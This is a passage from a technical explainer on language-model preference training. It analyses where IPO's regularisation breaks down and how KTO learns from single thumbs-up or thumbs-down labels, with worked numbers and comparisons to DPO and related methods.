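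IPO can also leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, because it measures the margin relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^8$ times as likely as the preferred one, and $\beta=0.1$. IPO's loss on that pair is zero when the margin is 5, which still leaves the rejected response about 20 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the general condition: a pair stays in the wrong order at zero loss whenever the reference policy's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. A smaller $\beta$ would fix the order but would weaken the regularisation on every other pair.

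*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) objects that IPO uses the same target for every pair. In DPO's terms, the target is an implicit reward gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference under Bradley–Terry. That is too much for a pair on which people are almost evenly split and too little for a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong. Rho proposes a rival method that trains a reward model to tell such pairs apart, but the objection follows directly from IPO's loss. IPO can average the labels and recover differences in win rate when responses recur across many comparisons, but if each pair has one label and its responses appear nowhere else, the loss contains no information about how strong the preference was.

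## Does IPO's regularisation hold up in language models?

The objective behind IPO penalises the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which depends on the probability of every response the policy might write, but IPO's loss depends only on the margins of the pairs in the dataset. The two have the same optimum under conditions that a bandit problem can meet but a preference dataset for a language model usually can't. A developer could train with IPO until every pair's margin equals its target and still end up with a policy far from the reference.

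### What the loss leaves free

Expanding the square in IPO's loss shows what has taken the place of the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues use this form in their code. After multiplying by β and dropping terms that don't depend on the policy, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \beta h^2.$$

The first term rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response, and the second penalises the square of the margin $h$. As before, $u(y)$ is the log-ratio of $y$. If both responses are independent draws from $\mu$, the average of $h^2$ is twice the variance of $u$ over $\mu$. The KL divergence is instead the mean of $u$ over the policy's own responses. IPO therefore penalises uneven changes in probability across the responses in the dataset. A policy that made all of those responses a million times less likely would have no penalty, despite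 having changed enormously, because it changed them all by the same factor.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) makes a similar objection using a single pair. Multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so the loss controls their ratio without keeping either one near its reference value. With $\beta=0.1$, the target margin is 5. Log-ratios of $+2.5$ and $-2.5$ meet it, but so do $-20$ and $-25$, where the preferred response is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. Both cases have zero loss and zero gradient, so more training on that pair would not fix the second.

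Razin and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Other responses must then become more likely, and the loss doesn't determine which. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" more likely. They trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. They mainly study DPO, but the argument applies to any loss that depends only on the margin. IPO should at least limit the damage from a given pair, because it stops increasing the margin once the target is reached.

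### Responses missing from the data

In the main text of the IPO paper, Azar and colleagues claim that IPO always regularises its solution towards the reference policy, but an appendix gives an exception with infinitely many minimisers. In that example, three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, but the dataset contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, in equal proportion, so IPO's loss fixes only the ratio of their probabilities.

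Suppose everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and would prefer either of them to $y_3$. At $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest whenever $y_1$ is $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times as likely as $y_2$. The table compares the untrained reference with two policies that meet this condition. The last column is the quantity IPO is meant to maximise, the win rate against the dataset's responses minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL divergence | Lowest IPO loss? | Objective |
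|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | No | 0.33 |
| Intended optimum | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.38 |
| Another minimiser | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 1.04 | Yes | −1.03 |

The last policy has a loss as low as the intended optimum's, but it almost always gives the worst answer and is much worse than no training by IPO's own objective.

Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes such cases by assuming that $\mu$ and the reference policy cover the same responses. Their proof treats the loss as a quadratic function of the policy's logits, the numbers that a softmax converts into probabilities. When $\mu$ covers every response, adding the same constant to every logit is the only change that doesn't affect the loss, and it doesn't affect the policy either. If $\mu$ omits $y_3$, adding a constant to the logits of $y_1$ and $y_2$ alone also leaves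 the loss unchanged, but it changes the policy.

A language model gives every possible response some probability, so unlimited samples from the reference policy would satisfy the theorem's condition. A real dataset usually has only a handful of responses per prompt, which leaves nearly every other response in the position of $y_3$. In practice, the policy probably stays sensible largely because it starts at the reference, takes small steps and shares weights across responses, but these factors help DPO just as much. Calandriello and colleagues, six of whom also wrote the IPO paper, acknowledge that offline training can produce a bad policy that chooses responses outside the data and still has a low loss.

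### Pairs that are not independent draws

Replacing win rates with individual labels also requires assuming that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A dataset that mixes outputs from several models can satisfy this assumption if the developer picks the model for each response at random. The assumption fails if the developer always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

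Suppose the strong model writes $A_1$ or $A_2$, equally often, and the weak model always writes $B$. Everyone prefers $A_1$ to $A_2$ and prefers both to $B$. If both responses in each pair were drawn independently from an equal mix of the two models' outputs, the win rates would be 0.875 for $A_1$, 0.625 for $A_2$ and 0.25 for $B$, and IPO would give $A_1$ a log-ratio $0.25/\beta$ higher than $A_2$'s. But if each pair contains one response from each model, the data never compare $A_1$ with $A_2$. Each beats $B$ every time, so IPO gives them the same log-ratio even though everyone prefers $A_1$.

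The margins stay bounded in both cases, unlike DPO's runaway margins, but they no longer reflect how often people would prefer each response.

### Whether to sum or average over tokens

IPO's derivation uses the probability of a whole response, whose logarithm is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In January 2024, Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source training code, compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 to score their answers to the MT-Bench questions. Its IPO code at first summed the token log-probabilities. Hugging Face later corrected the code to average them and reran the experiments. In the new results, IPO did about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data.

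Summing or averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes a large difference because IPO's target is a fixed number. At $\beta=0.1$, the target for the summed version is a total margin of 5. With averaging, the target for two 200-token responses is 5 *per token*, or 1,000 in total. To get the same target with sums, a developer would have to set $\beta$ to 0.0005. When the two responses differ in length, the averaged margin is no longer the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the derivation from win rates doesn't apply.

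So the version of IPO that did well in Hugging Face's comparison was regularised far more weakly than its β suggests. Its result is good evidence that IPO can train a competitive chat model, but does little to support the theory behind the method. A published result for IPO "at β = 0.1" is also hard to interpret without knowing which convention the code used.

### Forgetting and overoptimisation

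Jiang and colleagues tested whether the regularisation preserves skills unrelated to the preference data. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and another on maths problems. They then trained each copy for one epoch on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs. Their own method, Maximum Preference Optimisation (MPO), replaces the reference policy with continued training on the earlier fine-tuning examples alongside the preferences.

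| Accuracy (%) | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

IPO caused slightly less forgetting than DPO on HellaSwag and slightly more on maths. Models trained with IPO also learned less from the preferences. On one TruthfulQA score, which Jiang and colleagues consider relevant to HH-RLHF, the HellaSwag model rose from 28.0% to 31.3% with IPO and to 35.3% with DPO. In a separate run without MPO's extra data, average accuracy over a range of benchmarks rose from 58.3% to 59.1% with IPO and to 62.0% with either DPO or MPO.

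These results fit the account above. A penalty on the margins between HH-RLHF responses can limit what the policy learns from those responses without protecting its answers to maths problems. But we can't learn much about MPO's loss from the comparison, because Jiang and colleagues kept training the MPO model on the tasks they then tested it on, and did not give DPO or IPO the same extra data. They also used the same hyperparameters for every method, so a different β might have given IPO a better balance.

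Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimisation more directly in a 2024 follow-up to their DPO paper, training models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC at several strengths of regularisation. With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. IPO therefore does not prevent overoptimisation, even though its loss gives each pair's margin a finite target.

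Early stopping isn't a reliable substitute either. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss missed the best checkpoint. That loss measures how well the policy separates preferred from rejected responses in a fixed set of pairs, which is only loosely related to the quality of what it writes.

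### Is one target for every pair too rigid?

Rho objects to IPO's uniform target but concedes that the low target on easy pairs is the source of IPO's regularisation. A target that followed unanimous labels would bring back DPO's overfitting.

Rho's alternative uses a reward model to raise the target margin for subtle pairs and lower it for obvious ones. Its results therefore depend on the reward model's outputs staying finite and reasonably accurate, much as in RLHF.

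Rho compared the methods on Reddit summaries, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. An AI judge compared each of 1,000 test pairs in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. Across sampling temperatures, the new method's wins exceeded its losses by 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO and by 31 to 35 points against DPO. Its lead over β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, was only 2 to 11 points.

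Rho attributes IPO's poor results to its uniform regularisation, and an ablation partly supports this. A version that only raised the targets for subtle pairs beat the base model by a net 80 to 83 points, while one that only lowered them for obvious pairs beat it by 48 to 52, not far above DPO's 42 to 45. On this dataset, then, restraint on obvious pairs, which IPO also provides, helped less than higher targets for subtle pairs.

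The margin by which IPO lost is harder to trust. Rho tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, while online IPO did best at 1.0 in Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation experiments. The models and training set-ups differ, so 1.0 may not have suited Rho's, but a search that stopped at 0.1 may have missed IPO's best setting. The comparison also uses only one dataset, and Rho developed the winning method.

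### What changes when IPO trains online

The gap between the squared margin and the KL divergence closes if the current policy writes both responses. For samples from the policy, the average gradient of the squared margin is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta h^2\big] = 4\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big] = 4\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

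The cross-terms vanish because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ over a policy's own samples is zero. So in online training, the gradient of IPO's penalty has the same direction as the gradient of the true KL penalty.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected update of online IPO matches that of self-play with a KL penalty, where the policy is trained to win comparisons against a copy of itself. This explains online IPO's link to Nash equilibria. Online DPO has no such connection in general. When there are only two possible responses, online IPO and online DPO share a stationary point only if people are evenly split between the responses.

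IPO-MD is a compromise that samples from a blend of the current and reference policies. Blending the probabilities of whole responses is infeasible, so in practice it blends the two models' next-token logits at each step.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 comparisons of Reddit summaries, to label pairs of news summaries from a 770-million-parameter policy. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged the results over three training runs per method. Online IPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons against online DPO's, 61% against SLiC's and 79% against those of a policy-gradient baseline. Online IPO and IPO-MD performed too similarly to rank one above the other.

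The 79% partly reflects the set-up. Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline's settings after 10,000 steps, then trained every other method for up to 30,000 steps and picked the checkpoint that did best against the baseline. They searched IPO and DPO checkpoints equally, so the 61% is more informative.

The same experiments come closest to testing IPO's central claim in a language model, which is that β continues to constrain the policy. At small β the two methods scored about the same against the baseline, but as β rose, IPO's score fell much faster. Calandriello and colleagues interpret this as stronger regularisation. That agrees with the theory, though win rates only indirectly measure how far a policy has moved.

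Online training also beat offline training by a wide margin for both IPO and DPO. Calandriello and colleagues point out that their task strongly favours online methods, since the starting policy could already write good summaries. Online IPO loses much of IPO's appeal because it needs a preference model and fresh samples throughout training. Its guarantee also applies to that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

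### Guarantees when the data cover only some responses

Recent theory asks what an offline method can promise when sampling more responses isn't an option. For a single prompt, one measure of how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. If three responses make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data, a policy that always gives the first has $C=2$, and one that always gives the third has $C=100$.

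Ideally, the amount of data a method needs would depend only on $C$ for the good policy we want to match. Barla and colleagues explain that DPO's guarantee depends on the largest $C$ of any policy, including policies nobody would want. For a language model, that number is extremely large. They class IPO as a heuristic that can work in practice but isn't proven to prevent overoptimisation.

Huang and colleagues (2024) obtain the better kind of guarantee with χPO, which adds a chi-squared divergence to DPO's KL penalty. This fits the formula above because, if the data come from the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from the reference is exactly $C(\pi)-1$, so the method penalises poor coverage directly. The policy that always gives the 1% response has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99.

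IPO's guarantee holds only if the reference policy produced the training data, but developers often train on other models' outputs. UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, contains responses from several models, including GPT-4.

Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for this situation. The method splits the preference data into parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To generate text, it weights each response by the lowest adjusted probability that any of these policies gives it. A response that only one policy favours, perhaps because that policy's data did not constrain it, therefore gets little weight.

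An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with a faster token-by-token version of PEPO beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons. The same model trained with χPO won 70.7%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. All results are from each method's best epoch.

The proof behind PEPO covers only the tabular case, in which every response has its own adjustable probability, and it requires an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of possible responses. No language-model dataset could come close to that amount, so the case for PEPO in language models rests on the experiments.

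## How does KTO learn from single good-or-bad labels?

DPO and IPO both need two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Chatbot users rarely supply that. They read a single answer and perhaps click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which produces a record with one prompt, one response and one label. KTO trains directly on these records. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such records are more abundant than preference pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect.

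The labels can come from automated checks as well as from people. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) mentions safety filters as one source. *Step-KTO* (2025) labels a solution to a maths problem by comparing its final answer with the known one, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to code, where running a program can supply the label.

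A developer who has preference pairs can split each one into a good record and a bad record. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this in most of their experiments but call it naive, because the preferred answer in a pair may still be poor. For feedback in the form of ratings, they suggest counting scores above a threshold as good and giving extreme scores more weight.

A weakness of single labels is that they depend on how strict each user is. One user may click thumbs-up for any answer that isn't wrong, while another does so only for an excellent one. Pairs avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers, so their strictness doesn't affect which one they prefer.

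Single labels also rule out DPO's way of removing $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term nobody can compute in practice. DPO subtracts one response's reward from another's so that the term cancels, but a single label comes with only one response. KTO instead uses an idea from research on how people gamble.

### Three ideas from prospect theory

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the version that KTO uses. KTO takes three ideas from it:

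- **Reference point.** People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some starting point, rather than by their total wealth.
- **Diminishing sensitivity.** A change matters less the further it is from the reference point. Winning $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than winning $1,020 instead of $1,010.
- **Loss aversion.** A loss matters more than a gain of the same size.

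Tversky and Kahneman combine the three in a value function, where $x$ is the amount gained or lost:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

To estimate $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, they asked 25 graduate students to choose between money gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25. With these values, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5, a gain of $200 is worth 105.9 and a loss of $100 is worth −129.5. In a separate set of questions, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome paid about $202.

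Prospect theory also describes how people distort probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to rare events. KTO leaves this part out because people who read a model's answer don't see the probabilities of the answers it might have given.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$ because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The power function's slope is infinite at the reference point, where every response starts because the policy and the reference policy are initially identical. The logistic function is also steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, but its slope there is finite.

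This substitution changes how much large gains and losses matter. Each tenfold increase in a gain lowers the power curve's slope by only 24%, so an extra dollar still matters a good deal after a large win. The logistic curve has a ceiling and a floor, and its slope falls almost to zero near both. KTO therefore nearly ignores responses that are far from the reference point, and the gambling data provide little support for this behaviour.

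### The loss

Let $u$ now stand for a response's log-ratio, measured from a reference point $z_0$ and scaled by $\beta$:

$$u = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0\right), \qquad z_0 = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The value of a record depends on its label:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(u) & \text{if the response is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(-u) & \text{if it is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

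KTO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going negative. Because $1-\sigma(u)=\sigma(-u)$, the loss on a desirable response is $\lambda_D\,\sigma(-u)$ and the loss on an undesirable one is $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, state the loss in an equivalent short form.

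The log-ratio takes the place of money. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The loss falls when a desirable response's log-ratio rises above $z_0$ and when an undesirable one's falls below it. If both weights are 1, every record has a loss of 0.5 at the start of training, when all the log-ratios and $z_0$ are zero.

The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens on either side of $z_0$. In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the RLHF objective, where it is the weight on the KL divergence penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduce it as a measure of risk aversion, but find that it has a similar effect in practice.

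The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO chooses the weight by label, so $\lambda_D$ applies to a desirable response even when its log-ratio is below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the two schemes agree if training ends with every desirable response above $z_0$ and every undesirable one below it. Both weights are 1 by default, so default KTO has a reference point and diminishing sensitivity but no loss aversion.

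### A baseline in place of a second response

The KL divergence may seem an odd choice of reference point, but it does the job that the rejected response does in DPO. DPO's derivation expresses a response's reward as $\beta$ times the best policy's log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Averaging this over the policy's own responses turns the log-ratio into the KL divergence, by definition. Subtracting that average then removes $Z(x)$:

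$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big] = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right).$$

The right-hand side is $u$, so at the optimum $u$ measures how much better a response is than the policy's average response to the same prompt. This holds for the toy prompt with three responses. At $\beta=1$, response C has a reward of 2 and the average is 1.35, a difference of 0.65. Subtracting the KL divergence of 0.32 from C's log-ratio of 0.97 also gives 0.65.

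DPO compares a response with one that a labeller rejected, whereas KTO compares it with all the responses the policy could generate. KTO's comparison is exact only if the policy is optimal and the KL divergence is computed exactly, and neither condition holds during training.

### Estimating the reference point

The exact KL divergence would require the policy to write many new responses to each prompt, which is slow. KTO instead reuses responses from the same microbatch, the small set of records that a processor handles at once. It pairs each prompt with the next record's response and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

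$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

Suppose the four prompts in a microbatch ask about tax, a bread recipe, a software bug and a poem. KTO pairs the tax question with the recipe, the recipe request with the bug fix, the bug report with the poem and the poem request with the tax answer. If the log-ratios of these pairs are 3, −1, 4 and 2, their average is 2, and all four records use $z_0=2$.

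Using the original pairs would take less computation, because the loss already needs their log-ratios. But these responses are in the dataset because someone judged them good or bad, and training changes their probabilities directly, so their log-ratios tend to be unusually large, whether positive or negative. The mismatched pairs avoid this problem but require an additional pass through the model.

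A true KL divergence is never negative, but this average can be, because the responses were not sampled from the policy. If they were sampled from the reference policy and paired with their own prompts, the average log-ratio would be zero or negative in expectation. KTO therefore replaces negative averages with zero, which reduces the estimate's variance but biases it upwards.

The estimate is crude. Neither model would normally answer a tax question with a bread recipe, so the log-ratio of that pair is a poor measure of how the policy's answers to tax questions have changed. It can still reflect broad changes, such as a shift towards longer or friendlier text. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that people's reference points are biased too, because people give too much weight to recently judged examples. That is a reason to tolerate some bias, but not to expect this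 particular bias to help.

When a developer has already fine-tuned the reference policy on the desirable responses, the estimate of $z_0$ quickly approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the developer can then set $z_0=0$ and skip the extra pass. Otherwise, they consider the estimate necessary.

Jindal and colleagues use a different reference point, the average log-ratio of the original pairs in each batch. They work with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Computing exact probabilities for these models is infeasible, so they are estimated randomly. Jindal and colleagues prove that the batch average minimises the noise these estimates add to the centred scores. Ordinary language models compute their log-ratios exactly and don't have this noise, so the proof is not a reason to prefer the batch average for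 them.

The batch average also depends on the mix of labels. Suppose desirable responses have a log-ratio of 10 and undesirable ones −10. With equal numbers of each, the reference point is 0. With nine undesirable responses for every desirable one, it is −8, which puts desirable responses 18 above it and undesirable ones only 2 below.

### Why no gradient passes through z₀

KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this to make training more stable, but there is another reason in the form of the loss. Raising $z_0$ lowers $u$, which reduces the loss on undesirable responses. If the gradient passed through $z_0$, training could reduce this loss by moving the policy away from the reference policy, which is the opposite of regularisation.

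KTO has no KL penalty in the RLHF sense, because nothing in its gradient directly lowers the KL divergence. The gradient on a desirable response raises that response's probability, and $z_0$ affects only the gradient's strength. If the log-ratio and $z_0$ rise together, $u$ stays the same and the gradient does not weaken. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore claim too much in their explanation of $z_0$. They argue that if a policy raises a desirable response's log-ratio in some blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to learn what specifically makes the response desirable.

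### Which responses move the policy

To get the gradient for one record, differentiate $\lambda_D\,\sigma(-u)$ or $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$. The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and with $z_0$ fixed, $u$ changes by $\beta$ for each unit of log-probability. So

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

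with a minus sign for a desirable response and a plus sign for an undesirable one. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones.

The size of a response's gradient depends on the weight $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and falls towards zero on both sides. For a desirable response with $z_0=2$, $\beta=0.1$ and a log-ratio of 5, $u=0.1\times(5-2)=0.3$ and the weight is $0.574\times0.426=0.244$, close to the maximum. If the log-ratio is −60 instead, $u=-6.2$ and the weight is $0.0020\times0.998=0.0020$. The policy is badly wrong about the second response, but that response gets only about 1/120 of the first one's weight.

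DPO does the reverse. Its weight is $\sigma(-\beta h)$, and if the rejected response has a log-ratio of 2, then $\beta h$ equals $u$ and the two methods are directly comparable:

| Log-ratio of the good response | $u$ | KTO weight, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ | DPO weight, $\sigma(-u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −6.2 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −20 | −2.2 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.426 |
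| 30 | 2.8 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

KTO's weight is DPO's weight multiplied by $\sigma(u)$. This factor is close to 1 for responses the policy already favours, so the two methods treat those almost identically. Unlike IPO, KTO has no finite target, so it never pushes a desirable response back down. When $u$ is strongly negative, $\sigma(u)$ is close to zero and nearly cancels the push that DPO would give. IPO differs most from KTO here, because its push keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative.

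Log-ratios add up over tokens, so modest changes per token can produce a log-ratio of −60. A 200-token response reaches −60 if the policy makes each token 26% less likely on average, and a 1,000-token response reaches it at 6% per token. KTO doesn't divide by length, so long responses move onto the flat part of the curve sooner than short ones.

A smaller $\beta$ widens the steep part. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to half its maximum when the log-ratio is about 18 away from $z_0$. That distance is 3.5 at $\beta=0.5$ and 176 at $\beta=0.01$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 in most cases, lower values for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and values up to 0.5 for a reference policy that already performs very well.

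### Mislabelled or merely difficult?

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a record's contribution to the gradient approaches zero as its log-ratio moves infinitely far above or below $z_0$, provided the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded. They see this as a possible advantage because real feedback is noisy, and a response labelled desirable that has a very negative log-ratio may be mislabelled.

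If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a rude answer, but the dataset also contains hundreds of rude answers correctly labelled thumbs-down, training on those lowers the probability of rude answers in general, including this one. As this answer's log-ratio falls, its mistaken label has less and less effect on KTO's updates. In DPO, a mislabelled pair would have more effect as the rest of the data moved the model further from the mistaken preference.

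This protection depends on the other records. Every log-ratio starts at zero, so at first a mislabelled record has the same weight as a correct one with the same label. If the rude answer were the only one of its kind in the data, no other records would counteract the mistaken label, and KTO would make the answer more likely.

The same mechanism can discard correct data. Suppose most long answers in a dataset are rambling and labelled bad, but a few are careful proofs that experts labelled good. Training on the rambling answers may lower the probability of long answers generally, including the proofs. If the proofs' log-ratios fall far enough before the policy learns the difference, KTO will mostly ignore them, even though they are the examples it needs to learn from. This happens because the loss contains only the label and the log-ratio, and neither shows whether an example is difficult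 or mislabelled.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting. At $\beta=0.01$, the response with a log-ratio of −60 has a weight of 0.227, compared with 0.002 at $\beta=0.1$. The gradient also includes a factor of $\beta$, so the response's contribution to the gradient is about 11 times as large. But a mislabelled response at −60 would get the same increase, so lowering $\beta$ makes KTO less resistant to noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better when there is enough noise or contradiction.

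### When bad examples outnumber good ones

Preference pairs contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks may be unbalanced. With 100 desirable records, 1,000 undesirable ones and both loss weights set to 1, the undesirable records have ten times as much total weight in the gradient at the start of training. The policy would mainly learn what to avoid, and the probability removed from undesirable responses could go to responses that nobody has judged.

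Ethayarajh and colleagues correct for this with $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable records, they recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac32.$$

With one desirable record for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U=1$, the fraction is $\lambda_D/10$, so $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. If the proportions are reversed and $\lambda_D=1$, $\lambda_U$ should be between about 6.7 and 10.

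The weights also determine how good a response's ratings must be before KTO promotes it. Suppose many users rate the same response and a fraction $p$ of them like it. Its average loss is

$$\lambda_D\,p\,\sigma(-u) + \lambda_U(1-p)\,\sigma(u) = \lambda_D\,p + \big[\lambda_U(1-p)-\lambda_D\,p\big]\,\sigma(u).$$

This falls as $u$ rises when $p$ is greater than $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. With equal weights, KTO makes a response more likely if more than half its ratings are good. With $\lambda_D=10$ and $\lambda_U=1$, the threshold is 1/11, which equals the share of desirable records in the dataset, so KTO promotes responses with above-average ratings. With $\lambda_D=15$, the threshold drops to 1/16, and some responses with below-average ratings also become more likely. At these two settings, an accidental thumbs-up counts 10 or 15 times as much as an accidental thumbs-down.

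The recommended range comes from experiments. With imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a ratio of 4:3 in favour of desirable records worked best on a mixture of three preference datasets, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. When Jindal and colleagues varied the mix of labels, their diffusion model also gained more from desirable examples than from undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they penalise bad ones, and suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

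This reverses loss aversion. If KTO weighted losses and gains as the median student in the gambling experiment did, undesirable records would have 2.25 times the total weight of desirable ones, a desirable-to-undesirable ratio of 0.44.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that prospect theory helps explain why earlier methods work. They define a *human-aware loss* as one with the form

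$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C,$$

where $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a positive factor, $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data. The distribution $Q$ determines the reference point. The value function $v$ must never decrease, and above zero it must be concave, meaning that it never gets steeper.

With both weights at 1, KTO fits this form if $Q$ is the policy itself and $v(z)=\sigma(\beta z)$. DPO fits if $Q$ always returns the rejected response and $v(z)=\log\sigma(z)$, with $\beta$ as the positive factor. DPO's value function is concave everywhere, so it gets steeper as losses grow, whereas KTO's flattens for large losses as well as large gains. This corresponds to the difference in the weights above.

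The paper also classifies PPO-Clip, the clipped loss in PPO, as human-aware, but its proof does not establish that PPO-Clip meets the paper's definition. For tokens with a negative advantage, the proof uses a value function that equals $e^z$ for all positive $z$. This function gets steeper as $z$ grows, so it lacks the concavity the definition requires. The proof shows only that the function never decreases. IPO also does not fit the definition in the way DPO does, because its loss rises again once the margin passes the target, so the corresponding value function would have to decrease.

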